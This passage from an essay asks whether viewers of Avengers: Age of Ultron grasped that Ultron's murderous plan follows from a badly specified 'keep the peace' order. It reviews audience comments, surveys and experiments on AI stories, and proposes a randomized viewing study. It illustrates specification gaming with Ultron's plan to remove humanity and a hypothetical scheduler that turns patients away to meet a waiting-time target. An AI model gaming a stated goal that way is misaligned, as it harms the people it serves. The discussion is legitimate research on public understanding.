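Ordinary viewers left far more responses to the film than critics did, but most are numerical ratings. Rotten Tomatoes has more than 250,000 audience ratings and an audience score of 82 percent, which is a lot of evidence about whether people enjoyed the film. In the few comments displayed with the score, one viewer thinks the jokes made Ultron less meaningful, and another likes him because he is funny and is "the villain that the avengers created." None of these comments mentions why Ultron wants to kill people.

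### Study guides, a student and a blogger

People who explain the film to others, or to a teacher, have to be more explicit. Shmoop tells students that Stark wants Ultron to "anticipate and eliminate threats to humanity," and then calls humanity its own worst enemy. The quoted wording contains the misspecified goal, since people are among the threats. But Shmoop introduces the subject with search engines that finish your sentence and shoe advertisements that follow you around the internet. A student would learn that AI is uncanny, but might never notice that Stark's request was the problem.

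Calliq wrote the essay comparing Ultron with Asimov's robots for a college science fiction course in 2021. It is only one essay, but it is unusually good evidence because Calliq considered the idea of a badly worded order and decided that it didn't fit Ultron.

Calliq's essay compares Ultron with the robot in Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot." An irritated man tells the robot to lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among dozens of identical robots. Its makers badly need to find it because they have weakened the law that forbids it to let people come to harm, but it gets past several of their tests. Much like the broom in *Fantasia*, the robot is a literal-minded machine carrying out a careless order. Calliq recognizes this, saying that the robot was only following "his misunderstood orders," but calls Ultron's reason "more sinister," since he believed himself superior to humans and wanted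 to rid the Earth of them.

Calliq noticed how Ultron got from his mission to his conclusion about people, but still called him a rebel. The assignment may have encouraged this. Calliq was writing about the "Frankenstein complex," Asimov's name for the fear that robots will turn on us, and a student given that topic will tend to find a monster. But the film also gives viewers fair reason to call Ultron sinister, since he cuts off a man's arm in a temper.

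A few years later, a blogger came to the opposite conclusion. Confusing Middle's *Examining the AI Threat in Avengers* (2025) gives the misspecification reading, describing Ultron as "perfectly aligned with its stated goal (peace)" but disastrously out of line with human values, including our preference for existing. The post summarizes his logic as "No humans, no human suffering."

It is harder to say whether the blogger got the idea from the film. The post uses the vocabulary of 2025, when talk of AI alignment was common, and the blogger writes that the film has grown more relevant. Someone who already knows the idea can easily find it in *Age of Ultron*, but that tells us little about what a viewer who didn't know it would have taken from the film in 2015. The blogger also mistakenly places the trailer's line about being designed to save the world "early in the film."

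The post also illustrates two ways people now use Ultron's name. It describes work on AI alignment as an attempt "to prevent an Ultron scenario," where the name means a machine that pursues the goal we gave it and ruins us. A few paragraphs later, it says we are hoping that advanced AI will turn out "more Vision than Ultron," meaning benevolent, wise and fond of people, and here Ultron stands for a hostile character. One blog post isn't enough to show which use is more common in news and public debate, but if a careful admirer of the film switches between the two in a single essay, headline writers probably do too.

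One could count such uses by replacing "Ultron" with "the Terminator" and checking whether the sentence still means the same thing. If it does, the writer only needed a killer robot. The substitution changes the meaning of "an Ultron scenario" in the blog post, because the Terminator isn't trying to bring about peace, but "more Vision than Ultron" would mean almost the same thing.

### Stories and beliefs about AI

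Research on AI stories in general might help where a single film's viewers are hard to study. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, which Google and the polling firm Ipsos ran in July 2019. Forty percent said they learned about AI from movies or TV shows, nearly as many as named television reports (42 percent) or social media (45 percent), and three times as many as named their own experience with products that use AI (13 percent).

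These figures date from before most people had talked to a chatbot, but they come from the right period for this film. They make it plausible that some viewers learned something from *Age of Ultron*. They don't show what people learned from the movies, though some of the written answers hint at it. An American asked whether nobody watches science fiction, because "it ALWAYS ends badly." A Brazilian feared that an AI would "become too autonomous and turn against us." An Australian brought up *The Terminator*. All three expected trouble, but none said that it might start with a poorly chosen goal.

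Kelley and colleagues also cite a CBS News poll from 2016, the year after the film came out, in which 19 percent of people had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. So most of *Age of Ultron*'s viewers had already seen killer robots on screen, and any fear of AI they had after the film may have predated it.

*Age of Ultron* has a long chase through Seoul, and it earned $80.5 million in South Korea, more than in Britain. In 2019, when Kelley and colleagues asked people what feelings AI brought to mind, only 14 percent of South Koreans gave answers that the researchers classed as worried, against 30 percent of Americans. South Koreans were more likely to mention that AI was useful or futuristic. The two countries differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the film had no effect, but if it made South Koreans afraid of AI, that fear was hard to see by then.

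Surveys like this can't separate the effect of a story from existing differences between people who choose it and people who don't. To do that, researchers have to measure beliefs before and after people encounter the story, and preferably assign it at random. Several recent studies do at least part of this, though none uses *Age of Ultron*.

The simplest design is in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, before and after the event. People rated the risk from AI, how confident they were, and how much priority the world should give it, and the paper compared newcomers to the subject with people who already knew it. A theater could hand out the same questionnaire before and after a film. But people go to a book talk to hear a speaker lay out an argument, while Ultron gives his in fragments,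 between fights, to people who came for a superhero film.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) adds random assignment. Participants give their views on AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Four of the packets combine two types of AI system with either humanlike or plain descriptions, and a fifth, called Doomsday, collects articles about severe, large-scale risks. Participants also describe AI in their own words, so the researchers can check whether they pick up humanlike language from the articles. Ultron is a very humanlike machine who sulks, jokes and hates being compared with his creator, Tony Stark. If a few humanlike phrases in an article can change how readers describe AI, a full-length film about Ultron should have a much larger effect, and would presumably push viewers toward the rebellion reading.

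The film also makes Ultron both independent and conscious, so a viewer might be reacting to either trait. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) tests these traits separately. In one experiment, participants read facts about how autonomous an AI called Corion is. In a second, they read facts about whether it is sentient. Everyone then read the same account of Corion's workday and answered questions about how people should treat it, what harm it might do and how cautious we should be about AI. Participants in the second experiment rated their exposure to stories about AI at only 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 5.

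*The As-If Machine* (2026) is the closest of these studies to fiction. Participants use a computer writing assistant to write a story in which a policy risk happens to them, while others get a placebo task or a ready-made vignette. The main result, given in the subtitle, is that such stories "make distant policy risks feel close." The effect may not carry over to a Marvel film, because the participants wrote about their own lives, while Ultron's attack takes place in an invented city in an invented country.

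These experiments mainly measure feelings and opinions, such as how near a risk seems or how cautious people want to be. The question about *Age of Ultron* is whether viewers can explain why "keep the peace" is a dangerous order. A scale of how worried people are would rank someone who is terrified that machines will come to hate us above someone who is fairly relaxed about AI but understands exactly why the order is dangerous.

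### A study that could settle the question

Asking people now what they took from the film in 2015 would not work well, because they have had more than ten years to forget the plot and to read about AI. Some who say they saw it will also be wrong. When the MPAA surveys people about their moviegoing, they typically report more trips than theaters sold tickets for, so the MPAA scales their answers down.

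It would be better to recruit adults who haven't seen *Age of Ultron* and assign each of them at random to watch one of four things:

- *Age of Ultron* as released.
- *Age of Ultron* without the song, the attack on Klaue's arm and Ultron's other displays of temper.
- *Ant-Man*, Marvel's other film of 2015, which has no AI villain.
- The Mickey Mouse sequence from *Fantasia*, which Nate Soares prefers as a lesson about AI.

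Researchers would first ask viewers of either version of *Age of Ultron* to explain in their own words why Ultron tried to kill everyone. This question has to come before any list of possible answers, because a list that included "his goal was badly specified" would give viewers the idea being tested. Two readers would sort the answers without knowing which version each person had watched. The researchers would then ask whether Ultron would have spared humanity if people had been much kinder, to separate viewers who blame the order he was given from those who blame humanity.

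All four groups would also get a question with no robots in it: what could go wrong if a hospital tells a scheduling program to make sure that nobody spends more than four hours in the emergency waiting room? The program has no feelings, and nobody has tampered with it. Someone who has understood the idea might answer that the program could turn patients away at the door or move them to a corridor that doesn't count as the waiting room, while someone who has learned only that AI is dangerous might say that it could take over the hospital.

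The study would need a fair number of people. Suppose 20 percent of the *Ant-Man* group find a good answer to the hospital problem, and we want to notice if *Age of Ultron* raises that to 30 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² = 290.

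Four groups total 1,160 people. The researchers should repeat the hospital problem with a new example a month later. Some participants will have dropped out by then, so the researchers might start with 1,400.

If viewers of *Age of Ultron* can explain that Ultron wanted peace and that a world without people has no wars, but do no better than the *Ant-Man* group on the hospital question, they have followed the plot without picking up the general idea. If they do better on that question, the film can teach the idea. If people who watch the calmer version do better still, Ultron's temper gets in the way of learning it. If people who watch ten minutes of Mickey Mouse do better than both of those groups, Soares was right about which picture to put on articles about AI.

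This would show what people can learn from the film now. First-time viewers today have probably used a chatbot and heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, so they may understand more, or less, than the audience of 2015 did. To learn about that audience, researchers could take a random sample of viewers' reviews posted in May 2015 and sort them in the same way as the answers to the open question. With 400 reviews that give a motive, the share naming a misread mission would be accurate to within about five percentage points, at least for people who write reviews. The researchers should also report how many reviews they read to find those 400, because viewers who never mention a motive may well outnumber the rest.
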